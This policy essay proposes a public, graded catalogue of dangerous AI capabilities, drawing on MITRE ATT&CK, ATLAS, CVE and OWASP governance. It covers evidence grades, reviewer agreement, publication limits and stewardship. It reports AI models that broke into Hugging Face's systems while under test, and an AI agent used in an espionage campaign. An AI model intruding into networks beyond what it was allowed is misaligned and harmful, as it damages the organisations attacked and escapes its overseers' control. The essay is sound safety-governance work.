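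On a list of AI capabilities, however, the strict rule would leave the worst gaps where the possible harm is greatest. Autonomous hacking would qualify because of the Hugging Face intrusion, and deepfake fraud because criminals already commit it. Helping a novice produce a dangerous virus would not qualify until someone had tried it, and the first evidence might be an outbreak. Real use can also stay hidden, since the vast majority of incidents that organisations discover never become public, according to Strom and colleagues. With AI, much of the evidence of misuse is in the developers' own logs.

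ATLAS includes techniques earlier than ATT&CK does, and labels them with three grades that MITRE introduced in September 2025. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by grade. This is the best argument for grading, because readers who trust only real incidents can get roughly the list that ATT&CK's rule would produce, while others can still see the techniques that a strict list would leave out.

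Grading has drawbacks. Somebody has to keep the labels current, and they easily fall behind, as with the deepfake phishing entry still marked "feasible". A long list of weakly supported entries may also make the important ones harder to find, especially if companies and journalists copy the names and leave out the grades.

A capability list would do better with grades than with ATT&CK's rule, but it should borrow ATT&CK's demand for references and for a comparison with existing entries. The definitions would need some changes too:

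- "Feasible" could mean that a model has completed the task in a controlled test.
- "Demonstrated" could require the whole task under realistic conditions, for example against a monitored network, or with novices in a laboratory working on a harmless substitute for a pathogen.
- "Realized" should cover incidents that no person intended. ATLAS reserves the grade for techniques that a "threat actor" has used, which is an awkward description of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

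Both of MITRE's rules exclude capabilities that no model has shown yet. The company frameworks include some of these, such as OpenAI's Critical level of cyber capability. A public list could add a fourth grade, "anticipated", for capabilities with a credible written account of how they would lead to severe harm. This would allow some speculation, which the steward could limit by requiring testable definitions and removing entries whose supporting arguments no longer hold.

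The grades describe how good the evidence is and should not be used to rank danger. Deepfake fraud could be graded "realized" and help with making a virus only "feasible", even though the virus could kill far more people. Each entry should record severity in a separate field.

### Checking that people file cases the same way

A good definition is of little use if readers apply it differently. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 large and medium-sized companies in which 81% used ATT&CK, but 43% reported difficulty matching events on their systems to its tactics and techniques. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a guide to this matching, which analysts call mapping. The updated guide (CISA, 2023) covers common mapping mistakes and the biases that affect analysts' judgment.

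Reviewers would make similar mistakes with AI capabilities. Suppose a newspaper reports that "AI hacked a bank". One reviewer might file the case under autonomous intrusion, although the article shows only that a criminal used a model to write the phishing email. Another might correctly file the phishing but overlook a later paragraph about the model disguising the stolen data. A third might confuse finding a security flaw with exploiting it. Reviewers can avoid some of these errors by quoting the evidence for each part of the definition and leaving a case unfiled when evidence is missing.

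The steward can measure the remaining disagreement by giving two reviewers the same cases and keeping them from consulting each other. The share of cases on which they agree is a poor measure, because they would sometimes agree even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose Ana and Ben each sort 100 incidents into "finds a flaw" or "exploits a flaw", with these results:

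| | Ben: finds | Ben: exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: finds** | 45 | 5 |
| **Ana: exploits** | 15 | 35 |

Ana and Ben agree on 45 + 35 = 80 cases, so observed agreement is 0.80. Ana chose "finds" for 50% of the cases and Ben for 60%. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, both would have picked "finds" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the cases and "exploits" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The table also shows where the definitions need clarifying. In 15 of the 20 disputed cases, Ana saw an exploited flaw where Ben saw only a discovery, perhaps because the entry leaves unclear whether crashing a program counts as exploiting it.

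The correction matters most for rare capabilities. Imagine that Ana and Ben check another 100 incidents for signs that a model helped with a biological weapon. Both find no signs in 92 incidents and signs in two, but each also flags three that the other does not. They agree on 94% of the incidents, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance (0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905), so kappa is only about 0.37. They agree on two of the eight incidents that either of them flags.

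A high kappa shows that reviewers agree with each other, but they may all be wrong, particularly if the same company trained them. The steward should choose reviewers from different organisations and give them some cases that experts have already settled. Since one incident can involve several capabilities, reviewers should answer yes or no for each entry instead of choosing the best match.

Agreement matters more when people start counting entries. Virkud, Inam and colleagues observe in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* that organisations increasingly judge their security by how many ATT&CK techniques they cover, although it is unclear whether this is a suitable measure. Developers might similarly boast of testing for 45 of 50 listed capabilities. Such a count would mean little if each developer read the entries differently, or if one narrow test were enough to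 count a broad entry as covered. Strom and colleagues describe the problem with narrow tests in ATT&CK, where a defender who watches for one command that reveals a network's settings will miss an attacker who gets the same information with another.

### How much to publish

Details that help reviewers agree on an entry could also help attackers. An entry that includes a full test for biological capability might come close to a set of instructions, and a record of a successful hack might show others how to repeat it.

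Ee and colleagues addressed this problem in an October 2023 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They proposed extending ATLAS beyond attacks on AI ("effect on model") to harm done with AI ("effect on world"). The new part would break down broad aims, such as a hacking campaign, into techniques such as sending personalised phishing messages on a large scale. Like ATLAS, it would combine real cases with what research suggests is possible. But they advised ATLAS's owners to seriously consider limiting public access. They suggested sharing the information within a small group, such as the Frontier Model Forum, or publishing it after a delay, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

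Publishing the details of a dangerous AI capability might help attackers more than defenders. When a researcher reports an ordinary software flaw privately, the manufacturer can often fix it before the details come out. But a weakness in an AI model may be easy to exploit and hard to fix, and countermeasures to a biological attack could take far longer to develop than the attack itself. Delaying publication works well when a fix is on the way, but there may never be a safe time to publish a method of making a pathogen.

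ATT&CK supports the case for a public list. Strom and colleagues insist on public references so that users can trace each claim and judge its source. Public access also brings in contributors, and MITRE credits hundreds of people and organisations. If only the Frontier Model Forum's members could read the list, the companies whose models it described would control it, and an outside biologist could not notice that an entry was missing or badly defined. Legislators would also find it hard to base duties on definitions the public could not see.

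Both sides can have most of what they want, because the details that identify a capability are mostly not the dangerous ones. An attacker learns very little from the statement that a model can break into a monitored network without help, but may learn a lot from a transcript of the break-in. The steward should therefore publish the name, definition, boundaries, grade and general test conditions, and restrict the test materials, successful outputs and details of unrepaired flaws. Restricting test materials also keeps them out of the data that developers use to train new models, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished hacking challenges.

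If some of the evidence behind a grade is confidential, the public can't check all of it. MITRE's older category of "reported, non-public" evidence suggests that an entry can partly remedy this by stating that confidential evidence exists, what kind it is and who outside the company has examined it. For biology, even some definitions may need expert review before publication, since naming the exact step where most attempts fail could tell an attacker where to seek help.

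### A sample entry

The entry below is an illustration. Its identifiers, pass mark and wording are invented, and no organisation has adopted it. The incidents are real.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CAP-0012 |
| Name | Autonomous network intrusion |
| Category and level | Cyber offence; base |
| Definition | Starting with no access, the model enters a defended computer network without permission and reaches an objective inside it, such as copying a particular file. A person may supply a goal and computing power but gives no technical help after the start. |
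| Dimensions | Behaviour: gains and uses unauthorised access. Resource: an organisation's network and data. Technology: ordinary business systems with active monitoring. Human involvement: none after the start. User's skill: no security training. |
| Path to severe harm | Theft, extortion or sabotage against many organisations at once, without the skilled people such attacks used to require. |
| Neighbouring entries | CAP-0009: finds an unknown flaw but does not use it. CAP-0011: carries out stages of an intrusion while a person directs the attack. CAP-0015: deceives staff into handing over money or information without entering the network. |
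| Test conditions | An isolated copy of a realistic network that the model has not seen before, with working defences and no hints. Testers report the tools, token budget, time, cost and number of attempts, and compare the result with that of a skilled human team. They test with safeguards off and report a second result with safeguards on. |
| Pass mark | The model reaches the objective on at least half of the test networks, with no more than ten attempts on each. |
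| Evidence for each grade | Anticipated: a credible written path to severe harm. Feasible: success on a simplified network. Demonstrated: a pass under the full test conditions. Realized: a documented intrusion outside a test environment, whether or not a person intended it. |
| Current grade | Realized |
| Main evidence | The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 by models that OpenAI was testing. |
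| Disputed case | In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers used an AI agent to link the stages. Reviewers file it under CAP-0011 unless they find evidence that people gave the agent no technical help after the start. |
| Severity | High. Damage depends on the target and on how many networks the model can attack at once. |
| Legitimate use | Testing a network with its owner's permission. |
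| Public information | Everything in this entry, with a summary of each test result. |
| Restricted information | Designs of the test networks, transcripts of successful attacks and details of unrepaired flaws. |
| Agreement between reviewers | Not yet measured. Two reviewers from different organisations will judge the same 100 cases, and the steward will publish their kappa. |
| Last reviewed | 5 December 2026 |

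## Choosing who runs the list

Someone has to decide whether an entry like CAP-0012 belongs on a capability list, how to word it and when to change its grade. MITRE's staff make these decisions for ATT&CK, and volunteers make them for the OWASP Top 10. Both lists are widely used, but both ways of running a list have had problems. In 2017 OWASP rejected a draft of its Top 10 after critics accused the people behind it of promoting a product. In 2025 CVE, which MITRE also runs, came within hours of losing its only source of funding.

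### From proposal to published entry

Anyone may send MITRE a proposal for ATT&CK, with the references and comparison MITRE asks for. MITRE's staff then decide whether to create a new technique, add the material to an existing one, or reject the proposal. They publish what they accept in a later version.

In February 2026 MITRE set up a 12-member Advisory Council for ATT&CK. The members include people from CISA, Purdue University, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Google, four from security companies such as CrowdStrike, and two of MITRE's own managers. They advise on strategy, content, quality standards and the programme's long-term survival. MITRE (2026) describes the council as independent but gives it no governing authority and promises only to consider its recommendations. The council therefore can't overrule MITRE's staff when they refuse a contributor's technique. Leaving these decisions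 to the staff does keep ATT&CK consistent, because one team applies the same admission rule to every proposal.

MITRE does more of the work on CWE in public. A proposal starts as a submission form. MITRE processes the proposal and moves it to a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can read it and comment during drafting. The finished entry appears in a new version of CWE. MITRE's *News & Events* (2025) announced in April 2025 that the repository had become fully public, so outsiders can now see which proposals are waiting.

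CWE also has an international board and several working groups. One group looks for AI-related weaknesses that CWE covers poorly, and anyone can email to ask to join, according to MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*. New entries are a small part of the work. MITRE's April 2025 release added three weaknesses and made major changes to 135 existing entries. The steward of a capability list should probably expect to spend most of its staff time on upkeep too.

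OWASP works differently because volunteers run its projects. The technology site TechBeacon explained in 2017 that each project belongs to its leaders, who make the major decisions at their own pace. For the Top 10, the leaders ask companies for data on the flaws they have found, analyse the data, publish a draft and invite comments before they release the final list. They now use the survey of practitioners to choose two of the ten entries.

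Security companies help pay for some of this work. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes the Top 10 for applications built on language models, announced the new edition and four new sponsors in the same press release. F5 and WitnessAI became Gold sponsors, and Evoke Security and Mondoo became Silver sponsors. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10 and sits on the project's board, is also chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. These ties don't show that a sponsor has influenced an entry, but a company that sells a defence benefits when a well-known list includes the danger its product addresses, and OWASP has already had a bitter argument about such a case.

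### The 2017 dispute at OWASP

In spring 2017 Jeff Williams and Dave Wichers, the Top 10's original leaders, released a draft of the next edition. Most of the controversy concerned one new category, "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection", which described a missing defence, while the other categories mostly described flaws such as SQL injection. According to the draft, most applications couldn't detect, block or respond to attacks, and this was a serious risk in itself.

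Williams was also the chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold Contrast Protect, a product that used runtime application self-protection (RASP) to detect and block attacks from inside a running application. He advertised on the company's blog that Contrast Protect met the new requirement. TechBeacon reported that Wichers' company, Aspect Security, was a Contrast customer.

Some critics objected to the A7 category itself. John Steven of the software company Synopsys said that the Top 10 was supposed to list vulnerabilities, and that OWASP should rename the list if it was really about things vendors like to talk about. Others complained that the data didn't support A7. James Kettle, head of research at the security testing company PortSwigger, saw "a fair amount of evidence" that a company had put A7 there to sell more of its products. Mic Whitehorn-Gillam, a consultant at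 Secure Ideas, found that allegation unsettling but thought the evidence was too weak to confirm it.

In *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams denied any commercial motive. He wrote that more than 20 companies sold RASP products, and that both Contrast and Aspect gained far more from familiar categories such as SQL injection. He called the Top 10 the most open OWASP project because anyone could submit data or comment on the draft, although very few people did. He pointed out that its leaders had always added some risks on expert advice, before data were available. In 2013, for example, they had added the use of software libraries with known vulnerabilities, which the industry had underrated. He also suggested that people who attacked applications for a living might dislike the idea of blocking attacks.

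Parts of this reply are persuasive. A list that waits for complete data will be late, and some of the critics had commercial interests too, because they worked for companies that sold testing. But Contrast would still have benefited, along with the 20 other vendors. A public comment period also doesn't remove the conflict if the people who wrote the draft decide which comments to accept.

The senior OWASP employee responsible for projects defended the process on the OWASP blog in May. He said that he had seen no violation of the organisation's rules, noted that the data behind the draft were public, and asked anyone who disagreed to submit a specific complaint. If he was right, OWASP's rules allowed project leaders to propose a category that matched their own company's product and to decide on it themselves.

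OWASP rejected the draft at its summit in June and put a new team led by Andrew van der Stock in charge. It reopened the call for data, began a survey to choose up to two new categories, and moved the deadline from the summer to November. The final edition did not include A7.

Nobody established why Williams and Wichers had proposed the category, and a steward will rarely be able to determine people's motives. It can avoid the question by letting people with a financial interest propose and argue for an entry but not vote on it. Disclosure alone would not have prevented this dispute, since Williams had openly linked the category to his company's product.

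### The CVE funding scare

On 15 April 2025, MITRE told CVE's board that the US government did not intend to renew the contract for running the programme. The contract was due to lapse the next day. MITRE said that existing records would stay online but that it would add no new ones after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The lapse would also have affected CWE. Late that night, CISA, which pays for the programme, extended the contract by 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, put the contract's value at $57.8 million in *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months*.

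CISA later denied that money had been the problem. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, a senior agency official blamed "a contract administration issue", which CISA had resolved in time. If so, the episode is an even stronger argument against relying on a single funder, because paperwork at one agency nearly stopped a service that companies and governments worldwide use every day, even though the agency had the money and wanted to keep paying.

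On 16 April some board members announced the CVE Foundation (2025), a non-profit that they hoped would take over the programme. They had worked on the plan for a year because members of the board had long worried that dependence on one government threatened CVE's neutrality as well as its survival. The foundation aimed to launch that December, according to CyberScoop's *CVE Foundation eyes year-end launch following 11th-hour rescue of MITRE program*. But in September 2025 CISA published its own vision for the programme, which called for "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship". The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo* described the agency as appearing to assert control.

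The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposed a larger change. Its *CVE at a Crossroads* recommends a "Global Vulnerability Catalog" funded by several governments, philanthropies and industry, with non-US governments represented in its leadership. The catalogue would keep every existing CVE number. National or regional programmes would build other services on top of it, so countries could manage vulnerabilities differently while still using the same names for them.

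So far none of these proposals has replaced the old arrangement. At a meeting in January 2026, the board learned that there would be "no funding cliff" when the extension ended in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE now has a protected place in CISA's budget, where it used to compete with other projects for leftover money. The CVE Foundation began to reconsider its plans. The European Union has launched its own vulnerability database, but built it around CVE numbers.

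The new contract did not give the board more power. MITRE still makes the final decisions, and it has refused one board member's repeated requests to see the contract, citing legal protections. Tod Beardsley, a board member who works for the security company runZero, writes in a post for the company (2026) that CISA holds only three of the 24 seats and can't appoint anyone to the others, but has outsized influence because it pays for everything. He would like the board to have enough authority to demand better records and make MITRE update the programme's website.

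Congress has considered putting the CVE programme into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June on a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Beardsley, the amendment would let CVE carry unspent money into the next year and accept contributions from abroad. It would also put CISA formally in charge, cut the board to 15 members and let CISA's director appoint the rotating members, but remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 30 June the House of Representatives voted down the rule for debating the bill, so the amendment was neither adopted nor rejected. CISA officials have since warned that rigid rules could make the programme less able to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA's own reform plan, which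 *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) described in November, also includes changes to governance.

The amendment would make the list's funding more secure by giving one government more control over the list. Beardsley likes much of it but worries that other countries might respond by setting up their own numbering systems. A split would do even more damage to a capability list. Duplicate numbers for a software flaw are a nuisance, but a table can match them. If two countries defined "enables a novice to produce a virus" differently, the same model could be judged dangerous in one and acceptable in the other.

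### Developers hold the evidence

Whoever runs a capability list would depend on AI developers for much of the evidence, and these companies have the most to lose from an unwelcome entry. Outsiders usually need a developer's permission to test a model before release, switch off its safeguards or read the logs of how customers use it. A developer could use this control over access to keep an entry off the list, or to have it worded so narrowly that it doesn't cover the developer's own models.

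Companies can gain from an entry too. A developer that has already built expensive safeguards against biological misuse may want a strict entry that forces its competitors to build the same safeguards. A company that sells tests for hacking skill would benefit from many cyber entries. Like Williams in 2017, these companies might be right about the danger and still stand to profit.

CVE offers a partial model for working with developers. It lets more than 530 organisations, including Microsoft and GitHub, assign CVE numbers themselves. In 2026 it gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to do the same for flaws that their models find in certain software (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik had said in April that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026).

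A developer that reports a flaw in somebody else's software gets credit for a useful discovery, but one that reports that its own model can break into a defended network may get new duties. A capability list could let developers file dated test results for their own models, but only the list's steward should write the definitions and set the grades. Outside testers should be able to file results for the same models. If a developer reports that its model failed a task and a government laboratory reports that it succeeded, the steward can publish both results with the tools and token budgets used, and readers can often see why they differ.

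CVE's recent experience is also a warning about workload. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that inaccurate AI-generated bug reports flooded software maintainers in the first four months of 2026. Later reports were mostly valid, but the bad ones had become harder to recognise. Katie Noble, a CVE board member who works for Intel, doubted that the programme could keep up. A public form for proposing AI capabilities would attract the same kind of submission, some well-meant and some not. Requiring references and a comparison with existing entries would discourage some of it, but the steward would still need paid reviewers, because volunteers who revise a list every three years could not do this work in their spare time.

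### Four possible stewards

An industry body, a government institute, an independent non-profit and an international body could each run a capability list. The table gives a judgment of how they would compare.

| Steward | Access to evidence | Independence | Speed | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Best, as long as members agree to share | Weakest, because its members would face the duties | Fast when members agree, slow when an entry would hurt one of them | Secure while members find the body useful |
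| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Good, and may include classified information | Independent of the companies but open to political pressure | Fast with expert staff, unless politics gets in the way | Potentially large, but from a single source |
| Independent non-profit, such as METR | Depends on agreements that developers could end | Good if no funder dominates | Fast | Least secure |
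| International body | Weak at first, since governments and companies would have to agree to share secrets | No single company or government controls it, but its members may bargain over entries | Slowest | Can survive the loss of one contributor |

The Frontier Model Forum could start running the list soonest. Many of the leading developers are already members, and they could compare unpublished results without giving them to an outsider. But they would be deciding which of their own products to call dangerous. An omission would look suspicious even if the members had good reasons for it, and lawmakers could hardly base legal duties on a list that the regulated companies could change.

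A government institute can examine evidence that nobody else may see, such as classified work on nuclear weapons. But government control also has disadvantages, as CISA's record shows. The agency has had budget cuts and changes of leadership, and by March 2026 it had gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director. In April, Cerkovnik said that a partial government shutdown was complicating decisions, although CVE's funding was secure. Political interference is another risk. A government that wants its country's AI companies to win might discourage an entry that would slow them down, and other countries would have reason to suspect this even when it had not happened.

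A non-profit avoids both of these conflicts only if it has the right funders. MITRE is a non-profit, but its CVE program nearly stopped when one government contract was about to end. OWASP, also a non-profit, takes money from security vendors. A non-profit that depended on AI developers for money would be in much the same position as an industry body, and outsiders might also mistakenly think it was independent.

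An international body would have the best claim to represent people in countries that have no frontier developer but could still suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic. It would also reduce the risk of rival lists. But it would be slow to set up, because governments would have to agree on membership, voting and funding before anyone wrote the first entry. By then, the models that prompted the effort could be several generations old. Some governments would also refuse to share any intelligence with others.

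The best choice for the first few years is probably an independent non-profit that works closely with government institutes. The institutes would repeat important tests, examine classified evidence and share their conclusions with the non-profit. Developers would submit results and comment on drafts but would have no vote. Governments outside the developers' home countries should have seats on the board from the start, which would make it easier to turn the non-profit into an international body later. The main weakness of this plan is that a developer could refuse to cooperate. Outside testers could still examine released models, but the non-profit would know little about unreleased ones unless a law or contract required the developer to share its results.

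The steward's money should come from several kinds of funder. Suppose the steward costs $5 million a year and has $1 million in reserve. If five funders give $1 million each and one leaves, the reserve covers the gap for a year while the steward looks for a replacement. If a single agency pays the whole amount and leaves, the reserve lasts less than three months. Five AI companies would be a poor choice because they could all leave over the same unwelcome entry. A mix of governments and foundations, with longer contracts that end in different years, would be safer. Any money from developers should go into a common fund, and they should not be able to withdraw it in response to a decision.

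### Rules for any steward

Whoever runs the list needs a few rules that it cannot set aside when a decision becomes awkward, the first of which should cover conflicts of interest. Everyone who decides on entries should publish their employer, their funders, and any shares or consulting work connected with AI developers or testing companies. Disclosing only current jobs is not enough, because former employees of a developer may still own shares worth more than their present salary. People with a financial stake in a decision should give their evidence but not vote.

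A second rule should require the steward to publish its reasons for refusing a proposed entry. Suppose a biologist proposes an entry for a new way models could help with an attack, and the steward turns it down. The steward should say whether an existing entry already covers the danger, the evidence is too weak, or the harm isn't severe enough. The biologist then knows what further evidence would help, and other researchers can see if the steward keeps rejecting proposals of the same kind. If the reasons would be dangerous to publish, the steward should announce only the refusal and show the reasons to a small group of outside experts.

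The biologist should also be able to appeal to people who took no part in the refusal. ATT&CK's council and CVE's board are poor models for this because both can only advise. An appeal panel needs the power to send a proposal back for a new decision or to order the steward to publish it. Developers should have the same right to challenge an entry they consider wrong. The entry should stay on the list during the appeal, marked as disputed. Otherwise, a company could postpone its duties by filing repeated appeals. The panel would also need a deadline, perhaps 60 days.

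Finally, the steward should name a successor before it needs one. When CVE's contract was about to lapse, the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that numbering could continue, but no successor was ready. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that it is unclear to outsiders who owns CVE's intellectual property. A capability list should have an open licence that lets another organisation continue it with the same name and identifiers. The named successor should hold an up-to-date copy, and the steward should keep enough money in reserve to pay for the handover.

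Confidential evidence is the hardest part to hand over. A developer that shared transcripts with one organisation may not have agreed to share them with the next, and a government may refuse to let classified material leave its laboratory. The steward should negotiate these transfers when it first receives the evidence. If it waits until it is about to close, its successor may inherit grades that nobody can check.

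## Scheduling releases and keeping versions comparable

After accepting an entry, a steward has to decide when to publish it. Publishing it quickly gives overseers more warning, but every change makes the new list harder to compare with the old one. OWASP updates its web list only every few years, while MITRE revises ATT&CK twice a year and CWE slightly more often.

### How often the security lists change

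| List | Latest releases | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 (web applications) | 2017, 2021, 2025 | Four years |
| OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | 2023, November 2024, August 2026 | One to two years |
| ATT&CK | October 2025, April 2026, October 2026 | Six months |
| CWE | January, April and October 2026 | Three to six months |

OWASP's web list used to appear more often. Kapernikov's *Owasptop10 2025* (2025) dates the earlier editions to 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2013, so the gap between editions has grown from one year to four. ATT&CK releases have become more regular. MITRE's *Version History* shows early gaps ranging from three months to more than eight, but a new version every April and October since October 2020. MITRE also issued an unscheduled CWE release in January 2026 to correct some wrong links between entries.

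OWASP's list for language-model applications is harder to date because the year in an edition's name can differ from the year it was published. OWASP released the "2025" edition on 17 November 2024, according to TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025). The third edition followed on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

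OWASP is slow to release new editions of its web list, partly because each one takes so much work. For the 2025 edition, the project collected data on more than 2.8 million applications, and OWASP reports that its team spent several months just sorting CWE items into categories. CPO Magazine's *OWASP Top 10 2025* attributes the slow pace mainly to the time it takes to develop tests for new flaws.

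Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, also defends the slow schedule as deliberate. In comments that Kapernikov quotes, he explains that three or four years without changes give the industry a stable target and time to focus on it. This reasoning suits a list that companies use in training courses, testing tools and contracts, which all have to change when the list does. Glas advises organisations to keep their own internal lists and update them more often.

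The drawback is that a danger that narrowly misses one edition has to wait years for the next. According to Glas, Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions (roughly, software that behaves unsafely when something goes wrong) had been just outside the Top 10 for several years before it entered in 2025.

MITRE can update ATT&CK faster because it can add a technique after a few documented attacks, without surveying the whole field again. A capability list would be more like ATT&CK in this respect, because one incident or well-run test can justify a new entry.

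### How much a capability grows during the delay

Suppose that evidence of a new AI capability takes six months to surface, because testers need time to find it and developers may not disclose it at once. If the steward publishes a release every six months, publication can take almost six more months, depending on when the evidence surfaces. This adds three months on average, so the steward publishes a capability an average of nine months after it emerges.

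Now suppose that some measure of the capability doubles every four months. This is an assumption, though broadly consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's finding on the length of cyber tasks. After a delay of *d* months, the measure has grown by a factor of

2^(*d*/4)

If the length of tasks an AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^2.25, or about 4.8, during the nine-month average delay of a half-yearly list. A capability that began with hour-long tasks would have reached tasks of nearly five hours by the time it was listed. If the steward released the list every four years, the average wait would be 24 months and the total delay 30 months. Task length would then grow by a factor of 2^7.5, or about 180, and the same capability would have reached tasks of about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work.

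| Time between releases | Average delay, including six months for evidence | Growth by publication |
|---|---|---|
| None (immediate publication) | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 6.5 months | 3.1 times |
| 3 months | 7.5 months | 3.7 times |
| 6 months | 9 months | 4.8 times |
| 1 year | 12 months | 8 times |
| 4 years | 30 months | 181 times |

Most of the benefit comes from shortening the gap between releases from years to months. Monthly releases would only reduce the factor from 4.8 to 3.1, because the evidence takes six months to appear regardless of the release schedule.

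These figures understate the average growth because they use the average delay. When growth compounds, the longest delays raise the average far more than the shortest ones lower it. On the four-year schedule, the factor ranges from 2.8 for evidence that surfaces just before a release to more than 11,000 for evidence that just misses one. If evidence is equally likely to surface at any time, the average factor is about 1,390, not 181. On the half-yearly schedule, the correction is small, from 4.8 to about 5.0. The calculation also leaves out the time the steward needs to review a proposal and users need to adopt the new release.

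In other ways the calculation exaggerates the problem. Nobody knows whether a capability will keep doubling at the same rate for four years. A model that can work 180 times longer isn't necessarily 180 times more dangerous, since a thief gains little from a month of autonomous hacking if a day is enough to rob the target. Faster progress also doesn't always require a new entry. For example, the sample entry CAP-0012 would still apply to a later model that broke into networks in half the time. Delay matters most when no existing entry covers the capability, or when an entry's grade no longer matches the evidence.

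### The identifier that changed its meaning

Frequent releases also give the steward more chances to make versions harder to compare. In version 19 of ATT&CK, published on 28 April 2026, MITRE changed the meaning of the widely used identifier TA0005. It had stood for Defense Evasion, the tactic of avoiding detection. Y-Security's *TA0005 Defense Evasion*, a copy of the old entry, lists 47 techniques for this tactic, such as disabling security software and disguising malicious code.

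MITRE had good reason to separate these two activities. An attacker who disguises malicious code tries not to set off the alarms, whereas one who disables the security software may leave defenders with no alarms at all. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) explains that defenders should investigate possible hiding to find out whether it is malicious, but should contain the damage immediately if someone has tampered with a defence.

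MITRE replaced Defense Evasion with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. It gave Defense Impairment a new identifier, TA0112, but reused Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005, for Stealth. MITRE's *Stealth* excludes techniques that modify security controls, so disabling security software, one of the examples in the old Defense Evasion entry, no longer belongs under TA0005.

Most techniques kept their identifiers and moved to one or both of the new tactics, while a few moved to other tactics, such as Execution. MITRE merged Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685, and renumbered the remaining sub-techniques. It also published a crosswalk, a table that matches old entries to new ones, in machine-readable formats.

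The crosswalk doesn't correct old records automatically. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security software, explains that each alert stores its own copy of the ATT&CK labels that applied when the software created it. If a user relabels a detection rule, only new alerts get the new label. A search for TA0005 can therefore return both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts.

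Imagine a company that switches to the new labels at the start of May, while attacks of both kinds keep increasing:

| Month in 2026 | Alerts about hiding | Alerts about disabled defences | Alerts under TA0005 | Alerts under TA0005 or TA0112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| April | 66 | 44 | 110 | 110 |
| May | 75 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| June | 90 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

A manager who follows TA0005 sees a 10% fall between March and June, although attacks have risen by 50%, and might credit a new security product for the improvement. Searching for both identifiers, as Elastic suggests, corrects the trend in this simple example. In real data, the search would miss some techniques that have moved to other tactics. Adding separate totals for the two tactics would also count some alerts twice.

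Because MITRE reused TA0005, existing searches kept working, which was convenient but also makes the error easy to miss. If MITRE had retired the number, the manager's chart would have dropped to zero and somebody would have looked for the cause.

Suppose eight models meet a capability list's definition of CAP-0012, the ability to break into networks, and the steward then narrows the definition to networks with human defenders on duty. If only three of the eight meet the new definition, a journalist comparing the two releases could report that fewer models can break into networks, although no model has changed.

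### Categories that keep their names

OWASP adds the year to its identifiers so that none is reused. The numbers are ranks, so they change with every edition. For example, A10:2021 is Server-Side Request Forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf, while A10:2025 is Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions.

However, readers can't tell from an edition's year how far a category has widened. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review by a security consultancy, counts 12 categories that OWASP has added since 2003 and only seven that it has removed. OWASP has merged others to keep the total at ten. In 2021 it merged cross-site scripting into Injection, and in 2025 it merged Server-Side Request Forgery, first listed only four years earlier, into Broken Access Control. A company that finds more Broken Access Control in 2025 than in 2021 may have less secure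 applications, or it may just be counting more kinds of flaw.

The data behind the categories have changed as well. OWASP analysed about 30 CWE items for the 2017 edition, almost 400 for 2021 and 589 for 2025. Its severity figures come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Between versions 2 and 3 of that system, average impact scores rose by almost one and a half points and average exploitability scores fell by nearly half a point, after weighting, so flaws looked more damaging and harder to exploit under version 3. OWASP combined the two sets of scores with a weighted average. It left out version 4 because that version no longer gives separate impact and exploitability scores.

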